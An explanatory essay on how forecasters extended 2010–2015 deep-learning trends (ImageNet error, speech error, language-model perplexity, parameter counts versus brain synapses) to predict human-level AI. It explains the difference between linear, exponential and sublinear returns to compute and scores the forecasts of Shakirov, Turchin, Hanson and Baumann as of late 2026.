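# Extrapolating Deep-Learning Progress from 2010–2015, and Whether AI Capability Grows Linearly or Exponentially with Resources

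## What was extrapolated, and what linear, exponential and sublinear returns mean

Deep learning is a way of building AI systems from large neural networks that learn from examples. Between 2010 and 2015, these networks overtook older methods at recognising pictures and speech, and they learned to play video games from the images on the screen. Around 2015 to 2018, several writers, including Vladimir Shakirov, extended these trends and concluded that AI could reach or pass human ability in the 2020s. Critics replied that the gains came from exponentially growing spending on computers and data, and that progress would slow once spending could no longer grow that fast. People on both sides spoke of "linear" and "exponential" progress, often without saying whether they meant progress per year or progress per unit of computing, which is an important difference.

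### Neural networks from 2010 to 2015

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, stacked in layers. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network in which each neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the layer below by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. The function can be as simple as one that outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer might give a probability for each label a picture could have.

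What the network can do depends on its weights. In a review of the field for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compared the weights to knobs and noted that a typical system may have hundreds of millions of them. To train the network, a computer runs a few examples through it, compares the outputs with the right answers, and calculates for each weight how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error and moves on to the next few examples. Afterwards, researchers test the network on examples it wasn't trained on. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. In a picture-recognising network, the first layer typically responds to edges, the next to small arrangements of edges, and higher layers to parts of objects. A deep network learns these features from the data, whereas engineers used to design them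 by hand.

None of this was new in 2010. Several groups had discovered the training procedure independently in the 1970s and 1980s, but most of the field had given up on it by the late 1990s. The main change afterwards was in the supply of computing power and labelled data. Graphics processors (GPUs), which can do many small calculations at once, let researchers train networks 10 or 20 times faster, according to LeCun and colleagues. Speech recognition benefited first. A deep network set a record on a small-vocabulary benchmark in 2009, and by 2012 Android phones were using networks developed from it.

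The picture data came from ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million photographs that people recruited online had sorted into nearly 22,000 categories. A yearly contest used part of it, starting in 2010 with 1.46 million pictures in 1,000 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The contest's best-known forerunner had fewer than 20,000 pictures in 20 categories that year.

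The contest scored programs by top-5 error, the share of pictures whose label was not among the program's five guesses. The organisers allowed five guesses because each picture had only one label but could show several objects. For example, a photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple.

The winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012, Krizhevsky and colleagues entered AlexNet, a network with 60 million weights that they trained on two GPUs in about a week. Its error was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the second-best team. The vast majority of the 2013 entries used the same type of network, and the winner's error was 11.7%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists 6.7% for 2014 and about 5% for a trained human. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported 3.57% from a combination of several networks, the deepest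 with 152 layers.

Progress in games followed a similar course. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih and colleagues trained a network to play 1980s arcade games using only the screen pixels and the score. In 2015 the same group extended the method to 49 games and reached human-level play on many of them. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, followed late that year.

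Three more measures often come up in arguments about these trends. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word. At a perplexity of 100, the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing among 100 equally likely words, so lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's average prediction error, or loss. The Elo rating, which comes from chess, places players on a scale where a lead of *D* points means odds of 10^(*D*/400) to one. A lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, and a lead of 200 gives about three to one. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated it for 123 milestone systems and found that it doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and roughly every six months afterwards.

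### Progress over time and returns to resources

The ImageNet results show how far the best error fell from one year to the next, but not how far it falls when the computing, the data or the number of researchers doubles. If *C*(*t*) is the amount of a resource in year *t* and *f* gives the performance achieved with that amount, the yearly results trace *f*(*C*(*t*)), while the returns to the resource are *f* alone. A fast trend can occur because performance rises steeply with the resource or because the resource grows very fast, and the yearly results cannot separate the two.

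The contest is a good example because the training data stayed fixed. Every group could train on the same pictures, so the fall in error from 28.2% to 3.57% owes little to extra data. But networks became larger and deeper, and more people worked on the problem. Russakovsky and colleagues counted 21 teams in the first three years combined, 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014. Anyone who extends the curve also assumes, usually without saying so, that these inputs will keep growing as they did.

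Optimists had some reason to think they would. LeCun and colleagues expected many more successes soon because deep learning needs little engineering by hand and can readily absorb more computation and data. This is a loose claim about returns, since they said that more computation and data would help but not by how much.

### Four forms of returns

"Resources" here means the computation, data, money and researchers' effort used to improve a system. For simplicity, the example below considers only compute and has it double every year, which is much slower than the real pace after 2010. The table shows four invented measures. Each is 10 in the first year, and higher is better. *C* is compute as a multiple of the first year's amount.

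| Year | Compute *C* | Exponential returns, 10 × 2^(*C*−1) | Linear returns, 10 × *C* | Power law with exponent ½, 10 × *C*^½ | Logarithmic returns, 10 + 10 × log₂ *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,280 | 80 | 28 | 40 |
| 5 | 16 | 327,680 | 160 | 40 | 50 |

With linear returns, doubling the compute doubles the measure. With exponential returns, each fixed addition of compute multiplies the measure by the same factor. In the table, each extra unit of compute doubles it. A power law has the form *y* = *k* × *C*^*a*. Multiplying the compute by a fixed factor multiplies the measure by another fixed factor, whose size depends on the exponent *a*. An exponent of one gives linear returns, and with an exponent of one half, doubling the measure takes four times the compute. With logarithmic returns,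 multiplying the compute by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the measure. In the table's last column, each doubling of compute adds 10 points, so each tenfold increase adds about 33.

Power laws with an exponent between zero and one and logarithmic returns both count as sublinear, since doubling the compute eventually less than doubles the measure. Under the power law in the table, each doubling of the measure takes four times the compute. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling takes a larger multiple than the last, so going from 20 to 40 takes four times the compute and going from 40 to 80 takes sixteen times. The logarithmic measure is higher in all the later years of the table, but if compute keeps doubling, the power law overtakes it in year seven.

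Reading down the columns shows how progress would look to someone who saw only the yearly results. The logarithmic measure gains 10 points a year, which looks like steady linear progress, although each step takes twice as much compute as the one before. The power law looks exponential, doubling every two years. More generally, if compute doubles every *T* years, a power law with exponent *a* doubles the measure every *T*/*a* years. Linear returns also look exponential, growing at the same pace as the compute. The third column, where returns are exponential, is the only one that multiplies by a larger factor each year.

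Exponential progress over time is not evidence of exponential returns, because sublinear returns also produce it if they follow a power law and spending keeps growing exponentially. Linear progress over time does not mean that a technology is close to a ceiling, because with logarithmic returns it continues as long as compute keeps doubling. If the doublings slow, progress slows in proportion. For example, if the doubling time went from one year to three, the last column would keep gaining, at 10 points every three years.

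Short records make the curves harder still to tell apart. The exponential, linear and logarithmic columns are identical for the first two years, at 10 and then 20. The ImageNet record is longer, at five or six contests, but a new method arrived in the middle of it, and that alone makes the fitted shape doubtful.

Current figures resemble the last column. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. The match is only suggestive. Models without the newer "reasoning" training, which teaches them to work through a problem at length before answering, had improved by only 6 points a year. The rate more than doubled when reasoning models arrived, so training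 compute cannot be the only cause of the improvement.

The form of the returns also depends on the measure, so a claim that they are linear or exponential is incomplete unless it names both the resource and the measure. If a chess program gains 100 Elo points a year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about 1.8 each year. Similarly, the winning ImageNet error fell by 5.0 percentage points from 2013 to 2014 and by only 3.1 the following year, which looks like a slowdown. As shares of the remaining error, however, the two falls were 43% and 47%, which show no slowdown. Sarah Constantin, a writer who compiled such trends, first judged that image recognition was slowing, but withdrew the claim in *more on progress in image recognition* (2017) after switching to the logarithm of the error.

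### The chain from time to general ability

A forecast that starts from a calendar and ends at human-level AI passes through several quantities on the way:

time → resources → prediction error → task score → general ability

Each arrow stands for a separate relation, and these relations can differ in form. The first depends on budgets, chip factories and electricity supply, so it could change for reasons unrelated to neural networks. The second is the subject of scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a language model's loss from its size, data and training compute. The third links average error to success at tasks people care about, such as labelling a photograph correctly or finishing a piece of work.

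An invented example shows how these forms combine. Suppose compute doubles every year, growing about a thousandfold in ten years, and error follows a power law in compute with an exponent of minus one tenth, so a thousandfold increase in compute halves the error. Suppose also that a task has twenty steps, all of which must go right, and that the error is the chance of failure at each step. If the error starts at 10%, the system completes the task 12% of the time. Ten years later, the error is 5% and the system succeeds 36% of the time. After another ten years, the error is 2.5% and the success rate is 60%. The task score has so far risen linearly, by 24 percentage points per decade, while the error has decayed exponentially and compute has grown a millionfold. A critic and an enthusiast could both cite these figures accurately to support their views. The task score must soon rise more slowly,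 because it cannot exceed 100%. ImageNet ran into the same limit, and its organisers retired the classification contest in 2017, when the winning error was 2.25%.

In *Three Observations*, an essay from February 2025, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the economic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". These claims are compatible because the first is about the link from resources to intelligence and the second is about the link from intelligence to value. Enormous spending can make sense even where each step up in intelligence costs several times the last, if the returns in value are large enough. But Altman offers no measurement for the claim about value, and he has an obvious interest in its being true because his company needs a great deal of investment.

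The last arrow is the hardest to give any form, because general ability has no agreed unit. In the Atari work, Mnih and colleagues used a general method, with one network design and one training procedure for every game, but they trained a separate network for each of the forty-nine games, and not all of the scores were good. As the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network that had learned one game could not play another well. Someone extending the 2015 curves to human-level AI had to assume some rule for getting from a collection of such scores to a single system that could do all of the tasks, as well as tasks it had not been trained for.

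## Extending benchmark curves to human level

In *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence*, Vladimir Shakirov (2016) of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology used results from 2011–2015 to argue that AI could quite probably reach human level within 5 to 10 years, between 2021 and 2026. He acknowledged that such arguments are weak, and that the better side in the debate might win by 60 to 40 rather than 99 to 1. He complained that sceptics gave dates without analysing the trends, and asked for a paper like his own that came to a different conclusion. In a journal version, *Review of State-of-the-Art in Deep Learning Artificial Intelligence*, Shakirov, Solovyeva and Dunin-Barkowski (2018) again compared particular systems with people to show what remained to be done.

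Shakirov used separate short series for different skills, mostly with two to five points each, rather than a single curve up to human-level AI. He had a human score to compare with some of the series, and he linked them with an argument from the anatomy of the brain.

### The ImageNet curve

One of his longest series is the winning top-5 error in the ImageNet contest. It fell from 25.77% in 2011 to 3.57% in 2015, a factor of 7.2, halving about every 1.4 years. The table compares the reported errors with a steady 39% annual decline that passes through his first and last points. The 2017 figure comes from *Introduction to Computer Vision*, and the 2020 figure comes from *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (Turchin, 2021), a later forecast of the same kind.

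| Year | Reported error | Constant-rate line |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 25.77% | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 15.31% | 15.7% |
| 2013 | 11.20% | 9.6% |
| 2014 | 6.66% | 5.9% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.6% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | about 1.2% | 0.3% |

The line fits fairly well up to 2015. The data are slightly inconsistent from year to year, because the entries for 2012 and 2013 used extra training images and the organisers changed some of the categories between 2011 and 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues still considered the years comparable, since the number of categories and images stayed the same.

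The error fell more slowly after 2015. By 2020 it was about four times what a constant rate of improvement would have given, and the halving time since 2015 had lengthened from 1.4 years to about 3.2. The 3.2-year figure is rough because the leaderboard Turchin used lists a 2015 error of 7.8%, while the contest's figure is 3.57%, so the two evidently measure different things. On the leaderboard alone, the error halved every 1.9 years from 2015 to 2020. Turchin concluded that the halving had "generally continued", but he also noted that nobody had beaten the early-2020 record by autumn 2021.

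The rate could not have stayed constant much longer in any case. Russakovsky and colleagues found wrong labels on about 5 of 1,500 test pictures, or 0.3%. A program that identified every picture correctly would still be marked wrong on most of these. The constant-rate line reaches 0.3% in 2020, and from then on a program could stay on the line only by reproducing the labellers' mistakes. Shakirov knew about the wrong labels and did not extend the line that far. He predicted only that the "real" error, which excludes the wrong labels, would soon be below 2%.

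### One annotator's score

Shakirov took 5.1% as the human error rate on ImageNet, a figure that comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that listed all 1,000 categories with 13 example photographs each, and two people used it to label contest pictures. The first practised on 500 pictures, then labelled 1,500 at about one a minute and got 5.1% of them wrong. The second practised on 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Almost half of the second person's mistakes came from not noticing that the right category was on the list. For 2.4% of the 204 pictures that both people labelled, neither gave the right label.

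The winning error dropped below 12.0% in 2013, below 5.1% in 2015 and below 2.4% in 2017. The year in which machines "passed humans" therefore ranges from 2013 to 2017, depending on which human score is used. The 5.1% score is itself uncertain, since with 1,500 pictures chance alone could shift it by a percentage point in either direction. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error of 4.94%, the first published result below 5.1%, but the difference is well within that margin. The paper also cautions that the result does not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.

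The first annotator and GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, also made different kinds of mistakes. Confusions between similar things, such as the contest's more than 120 breeds of dog, made up 37% of the annotator's errors and 7% of GoogLeNet's. Objects that were small or thin in the picture, such as an ant on a stem, accounted for 21% of GoogLeNet's errors and none of the annotator's. GoogLeNet also did worse than the annotator on photographs with colour filters and on drawings or statues of objects. A single error rate combines the network's advantage at telling similar things apart with its disadvantage on these other images.

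### Speech and translation

For each speech test, Shakirov had the error rates of two systems, Deep Speech (2014) and Deep Speech 2 (2015), and a human error rate.

| Test | 2014 | 2015 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHiME, noisy recordings | 67.94% | 21.79% | 11.84% |
| VoxForge, European accents | 31.20% | 17.55% | 12.76% |
| LibriSpeech, harder part | 21.74% | 13.25% | 12.69% |
| WSJ, read newspaper text | 6.94% | 4.98% | 8.08% |

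He wrote that machines had not yet overtaken people but had every chance of doing so in 2016. Extrapolation supports him, since if errors on each test had kept falling at the same proportional rate, machines would have passed the human score within about seven months on all three tests where people still led. But two points cannot show whether a rate is constant. The last row also conflicts with his summary, because the machine was already ahead on newspaper text in 2014, when it still made nearly six times as many errors as people in noise. Whether speech recognition had reached human level therefore depended on the choice of recording.

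Human scores in translation have a different weakness. The usual measure, BLEU, counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with human reference translations. On one Chinese-to-English test, human translators scored 35.76 and a network scored 40.06. Shakirov reported that the network's makers took an existing system that scored 33.2 and trained it directly to raise its BLEU score. This may well have improved the translations, but the higher score is weak evidence that the network translates better than people, because people don't translate with the aim of matching someone else's word sequences.

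Shakirov also assigned ages to networks that answer questions about pictures, using adults' estimates of how old a person would need to be to answer each question. The best network was "4.45 years old" in May 2015, 5.45 in November and 6.2 the following March. He did not extend this series, but at its average rate of about 2.1 years of age per calendar year, it would reach eighteen in late 2021. That date falls within his window, but it means very little, because the scores give no evidence that a network at "age eighteen" could do what an eighteen-year-old does outside the test.

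### Perplexity and the human limit

Language mattered most to Shakirov's case because he expected reasoning to come from it. When a network writes something inconsistent, it has given too much probability to the wrong words, so its perplexity can still fall. He inferred that a chatbot with low enough perplexity would write coherent stories, answer with common sense and reason logically. He thought this might happen within the year.

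To estimate how fast perplexity would fall, Shakirov used two papers from February 2016. In *Contextual LSTM (CLSTM) models for Large scale NLP tasks*, Ghosh, Roy and colleagues (2016) trained networks of several sizes on English Wikipedia. Shakirov's table gives a perplexity of 38 for the network with 256 hidden units (the neurons between input and output) and 27 for the one with 1,024. He predicted that the same design would get below 20 with 4,096 units and below 15 with 8,192. He thought that combining several of the largest networks and training them on 10 billion words might bring perplexity "well below 10".

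A power law through his two points gives a check on these numbers. With *n* hidden units, it has the form

perplexity = 38 × (*n*/256)^(−*a*), with *a* = log(38/27) / log 4 ≈ 0.247.

Each doubling of the units then cuts perplexity by about 16%. The formula gives a perplexity of 19.2 at 4,096 units, so "below 20" follows from his data. At 8,192 units it gives 16.2, which is above his forecast of 15. Reaching 15 would take about 11,000 units, and reaching 10 would take about 58,000.

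Shakirov also left out a data point, the 512-unit network that Ghosh and colleagues trained. For their best design, the perplexities at the three network sizes were 37.65, 31.02 and 27.10. The first doubling cut perplexity by 17.6% and the second by 12.6%. If every later doubling had cut it by 12.6%, the results would have been 20.7 and 18.1, and both of his forecasts would have failed. Even that assumption is generous, since it requires the slowdown to stop immediately. Ghosh and colleagues reported diminishing returns beyond 1,024 units, where the extra computation outweighed the gain.

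The other paper, *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016), used a different collection of text and reached perplexities of 54.1 with 512 units, 43.7 with 2,048 and 30.0 with 8,192. The first fourfold increase in units cut perplexity by 19% and the second by 31%. This doesn't show that returns to width were rising, because the largest network also had a second layer, processed words letter by letter, and made heavier use of dropout, a technique that helps to stop a network from memorising its training text. Of two single-layer networks with 8,192 units, the one without dropout scored 37.9 and the one with heavy dropout 32.2. Training time also rose steeply. On 32 GPUs, the network with 2,048 units took 34 hours to reach 43.7, while the best results took three weeks, about fifteen times as long for a perplexity 31% lower.

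For the human level, Shakirov went back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had people guess English text one letter at a time. Shannon concluded that each character carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information that a person cannot predict. Shakirov recalculated the lower figure as 0.648 and counted 5.5 characters per word, including the space, which gives

2^(0.648 × 5.5) ≈ 11.8.

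This is a lower bound on human perplexity, and he acknowledged that the real figure might be much higher. The same calculation with Shannon's upper figure gives 2^(1.3 × 5.5), or about 142. By this estimate, the networks of 2016, with scores in the twenties and thirties, were already within the human range. His forecast of "well below 10" was better than the best score he thought a person could have. So either reasoning would emerge at some perplexity below 27 that the method could not identify, or perplexity was a poor measure of reasoning.

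Perplexities for different texts are not comparable. Shakirov's list runs from 62 for a small standard collection to 8 for IT helpdesk conversations, presumably because helpdesk conversations are repetitive. The helpdesk chatbot's perplexity was therefore already below his bound for humans.

Six years later, *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models directly. In the first experiment, 60 people guessed the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary web text. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, was right 56% of the time, and even the smallest model tested, with 125 million weights, beat every participant. Seven people who played for about five hours did no better than the rest. The gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and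 colleagues counted only whole words. In a second experiment, 54 people judged which of two candidates was the true next token, and the estimated human perplexity was worse than that of GPT-2, from 2019. That estimate is less reliable because people are bad at stating exact probabilities.

Even so, language models were probably better than people at predicting text by 2019, when GPT-2 could not write as coherently as a person, let alone reason like one. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor must weigh all the plausible ones, including names and facts that no single person knows. Shakirov was right that lower perplexity would bring more coherent text, but matching the human perplexity score did not give models human-level ability.

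### Seventy per cent of the cortex

To get from separate skills to general intelligence, Shakirov divided the brain's cortex by function. He gave 15% each to basic vision, recognising images and actions, detecting and tracking objects, and speech, and 10% to reinforcement learning. He wrote that neural networks performed these functions, 70% of the total, at about human level. He gave another 10% to controlling movement, which he did not think essential to intelligence because people born without fingers still develop normal intelligence. That left 20% for complex reasoning, language and the use of tools.

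The cortex has a similar structure throughout, so Shakirov saw no reason for the rest of it to be much harder to match than the parts networks had already matched. Networks had taken less than three years to get from AlexNet's victory to the human score on ImageNet. In June 2015, "A Neural Conversational Model" described a chatbot that had beaten an older one, Cleverbot. Shakirov expected "the same < 3 years gap" between that win and human-level reasoning, which would put human-level reasoning no later than the middle of 2018.

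The argument depends most on this step, which has the least support. The share of cortex that a skill occupies does not measure how hard the skill is to build. The 70% claim also assumes that a network matches a whole region once it scores well on one related test. The 10% credited to reinforcement learning rests on networks that could each play only one game, either Go or an Atari title. Even if skills did add up in this way, something would still have to combine them.

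Shakirov applied the three-year interval from vision to reasoning without knowing whether the gap to human level was similar. When AlexNet won, its error was about three times the human error, so the gap that vision then closed is known. Nobody had measured the gap between a chatbot that could beat Cleverbot and human reasoning, and it could have been ten times larger. Shakirov expected fast progress because ten to a hundred times as many researchers and companies were now working on deep learning. That is a claim about growing resources, but his benchmark series contain no figures for resources.

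### Turchin's earliest dates

At the end of 2018, Alexey Turchin, who writes on threats to human survival, took up the method in *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*. He looked for the date by which dangerous AI had a small but serious chance of existing, around 5%. An engineer judging whether a bridge is safe similarly needs the earliest date at which it might collapse, and the median date is of little use. By "dangerous" Turchin meant able to cause a global catastrophe, which might not require human-level ability in everything.

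His main benchmark claim was that many measures of network performance had doubled every year since 2012. He thought that some important skills were 5 to 10 doublings short of human level, which put near-human performance in the 2020s, possibly as early as 2023. But his figures do not double every year. By his account, ImageNet error halved every 1.3 years, and BLEU scores for English-to-French translation rose from 37 in 2014 to 41 in 2017, a gain of 11% in three years. He extended the BLEU scores in a straight line to reach the professional level of 50 in 2023. BLEU also has a maximum score, so it is unclear what five more doublings would mean.

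Turchin combined this with other methods, including a survey of experts, the growth of hardware and network size, and theories of accelerating history. Most gave an earliest date between 2021 and 2025. The methods share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. He acknowledged in the 2021 revision that experts who answer surveys have seen the same trends.

In that revision, Turchin wrote that the earliest predictions, for 2021 and 2022, "became clearly not true", but that GPT-3 had shown that powerful universal AI was possible. He now expected roughly human-level performance around 2025 and put the chance of dangerous AI before 2030 at 10%. He also reported that Shakirov had updated in 2017 to a 70% chance of human-level AI within ten years. Reviewers of the first version had asked him to remove the specific dates in case they encouraged governments to race for AI, and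 he put them back once he thought governments were racing anyway.

### Extrapolating slow progress

The same reasoning gives very late dates when applied to a different record. Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, went back to a conference in 2012. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he estimated that the field had covered 5–10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration, and a few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. At that pace, the rest would take another 180 to 380 years. Hanson himself wrote "at least a century", at current rates of progress.

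Hanson kept asking experts until 2017. Most still put progress toward human ability at 10% or less, but the answers varied by field. The estimate was under 1% for robotic grasping and 20% for natural language, while in constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions) machines had been ahead of people for twenty years. Hanson asked about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, so that nobody could pick out the successes afterwards. This is an advantage over a list of record-breaking benchmarks. The method's weakness is that nobody can say what 5% of the way to human ability is, so the experts reported an impression, which Hanson extended in a straight line.

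The later answers are weak evidence that progress was accelerating. None of the experts Hanson asked in 2012 and 2013 reported acceleration. Four of those he asked from 2014 to 2016 did, in robotics, data analysis and language, and two of them dated it to the previous five years. Hanson recorded these answers but did not revise the post's conclusion.

Tobias Baumann made the best-argued case against short timelines in late 2018, in the s-risks.org post *Thoughts on short timelines*. Baumann (2018) put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within ten years at no more than 1–2%. If AGI were that close, he argued, ground-breaking results should be arriving all the time, and he saw none since AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. He did not count ordinary benchmark records, but a program that trained on one game and could then play many others well would have counted.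 He thought more money and interest might speed up progress, but doubted that they could do so by orders of magnitude. He also denied that ignorance about the future justifies a figure like 10%, because someone who gave 10% to every dramatic event they were unsure about would end up nearly certain that one of them would happen within the decade.

His readers disagreed about whether separate skills add up to general intelligence. A commenter named Matthew defined AGI as roughly human performance or better in nearly all precisely specified cognitive tasks, and gave it at least a 20% chance by 2030. In his view, machines would get there by passing benchmarks one after another until none was left. Another commenter, Brian, replied that making specialised skills work together was plausibly the hardest part, an objection that Shakirov's paper doesn't answer. Brian proposed the whole job of a company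 executive as a test.

### The forecasts in late 2026

The smaller forecasts are fairly easy to score.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shakirov: ImageNet error below 2%, leaving out wrong labels | "soon" | Met in 2017 (2.25% minus about 0.3%) |
| Shakirov: chatbots that write reasonable stories | perhaps 2016 | Missed by years; people still wrote more coherently than GPT-2 (2019) |
| Shakirov: human-level reasoning | mid-2018 | Missed; in 2022 models still ranked below people at answering questions and writing code |
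| Turchin: earliest dates for powerful AI | 2021–2022 | Missed, though he gave them only about 5% |
| Turchin: professional-level English–French translation | 2023 | On pace in 2021, with 46 of 50 points |

The speech forecast for 2016 can't clearly be judged right or wrong, because how the machine compared with people depended so much on the recording. The main forecast, human-level AI between 2021 and 2026, is harder to judge because Shakirov never defined the term.

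By Matthew's definition, which uses precisely specified tasks, the forecast has nearly come true close to the end of its window. Shakirov expected reasoning to come last, and in mathematics AI now reasons as well as the best specialists or better. OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991, in "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" (October 2026).

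Baumann's post has a stricter definition, the ability to do any intellectual task that a human can, and by that definition the forecast has failed. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026) reports that its model Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of them. A year earlier, "Remote Labor Index" (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) reported 2.5% for the best system. The gap is closing very fast, but a system that falls short on more than half of such projects cannot yet do every intellectual task that a person can. Baumann preferred a third definition, under which autonomous machines contribute at least half of the world economy, and nothing close to that has happened.

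Physical skills are further behind. In 2021 Turchin thought the path to a "robotic brain" that could prepare breakfast was straightforward over the next five years. "Can language models drive a humanoid robot?" (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested general-purpose models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

Shakirov gave a 70% chance of human-level AI before 2027. That deadline is a few weeks away, and the forecast will almost certainly fail on the stricter definitions. One such failure would not discredit it, since three in ten forecasts made at 70% should fail. The ten-year window looks more accurate than the argument for it. The ImageNet curve flattened, the predicted date for machine reasoning was wrong by years, and general ability came mostly from language models rather than from combining networks for sight, speech and games.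 His hunch that better prediction would bring better reasoning held up in language models, although his numbers were wrong.

The slow extrapolations have done worse. Hanson's pace would have added only 3.5 to 7 percentage points since 2012. Even in natural language, where the expert he asked in 2013 estimated that the field had covered 20% of the distance to human level, a steady pace would have reached only a third by now. Both figures seem too low for machines that prove open conjectures and complete two-fifths of a set of freelance projects.

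Baumann's estimate runs until late 2028, so it could still prove right. By his own test, though, early evidence counted against it. GPT-3 appeared within two years of his post and could attempt many kinds of task without separate training for each, which resembles the transfer between games that he had asked for. Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind whose earlier forecast Shakirov had cited, now gives "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 ("Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot"). Legg's term may demand less than Baumann's definitions do, but that can hardly explain the whole gap between 65% and 2%.

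## Extending hardware and network size to the scale of the brain

Forecasts built on test scores have to combine separate skills. Some early forecasters avoided this problem by ignoring test scores. They estimated the size of the brain, in connections or operations per second, projected when a network or computer would reach that size, and assumed that human-level ability would arrive at about the same time.

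The method is older than the deep-learning boom. Before 2010, Tim Tyler described how researchers had estimated the processing power of small parts of the brain and scaled the results up to the whole. These estimates implied that supercomputers would match the brain's processing power around 2010 and desktop computers around 2020. Tyler added that most researchers did not consider hardware the limiting factor, because nobody knew how to make full use of existing machines.

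### Parameters and synapses

Turchin applied the method to networks in 2017. He counted parameters, or weights, and treated each as roughly equivalent to a synapse, a junction through which one brain cell affects another. A Google network that learned to recognise cats had one billion parameters in 2012. A Google translation network described in early 2017 had about 130 billion, though it used only a small fraction of them for any one word. Turchin concluded that the largest networks had grown a hundredfold in five years, and that a network with 100 trillion parameters, the figure he used for the number of synapses in the brain, would appear around 2022.

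The arithmetic doesn't give that date. A hundredfold increase would take 130 billion to 13 trillion in 2022, about an eighth of the target. Getting to 100 trillion takes a factor of about 770, and at the same rate that needs

5 × log 770 / log 100 ≈ 7.2 years,

which points to 2024. Turchin may have started from the trillion-parameter network that he said Google was planning, since a hundred times a trillion is 100 trillion. In his later paper, Turchin gave 2024.

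The number of synapses to match was also uncertain. Turchin put it at 100 to 500 trillion for the whole brain, and the upper figure moves the date to 2026. He also cited the makers of the cat network, who estimated that the human visual cortex has a million times as many synapses as their network had parameters. That would be 1,000 trillion, ten times his lower figure for the whole brain.

The choice of networks matters even more. The table extends several of the series in his paper at a constant rate.

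| Networks counted | Growth | 100 trillion reached |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-3, 2018–2020 | 1,600-fold in two years | early 2022 |
| Language models in general | tenfold a year | 2024 |
| Largest ImageNet network, to 2021 | 230-fold in eight years | about 2034 |
| Second-largest ImageNet network, to 2021 | 40-fold in eight years | about 2044 |

The largest language model on Turchin's list, Megatron-Turing, had 530 billion parameters in October 2021. Growth then slowed sharply, with Google's PaLM at 540 billion in 2022 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 at about a trillion in 2025. OpenAI stopped publishing the sizes of its main models with GPT-4 in 2023, so larger ones may exist. But on Turchin's trend, models should have reached 100 trillion parameters in 2024, about 100 times the size of Kimi K2.

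Developers stopped prioritizing parameter count because larger networks take much more compute to train. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data. If the data grows in step with the network, compute grows with the square of the network's size, as Turchin noted in 2017. Going from 130 billion to 100 trillion parameters would then take about 590,000 times the compute. He hoped this would be solved by a training method OpenAI had just published, which tried many random changes to the weights, but developers kept the older procedure. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the large language models of the time were too big for the amount of text they were trained on, and that a smaller network trained on more text did better with the same compute.

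Large networks are also expensive to use, since a model has to calculate with its active parameters for every token it produces. A company with hundreds of millions of users has good reason to keep the number of active parameters down. Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. In designs like this, the total parameter count is a poor guide to how much computation a network does, and two networks with a trillion parameters can differ greatly in running cost and ability.

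### The "human dataset"

Turchin made a similar argument about data. Sun and colleagues at Google had found that image-recognition performance rose logarithmically with the number of training pictures, up to about 375 million by Turchin's account. Turchin extrapolated this trend to near-perfect performance at 100 billion images, equal to about a million hours of video. He compared this with a "human dataset", everything a child sees in twelve years, which he put at 100,000 hours or about 10 billion frames. Image collections were doubling every eight months, so he expected one of that size in 2021 or 2022.

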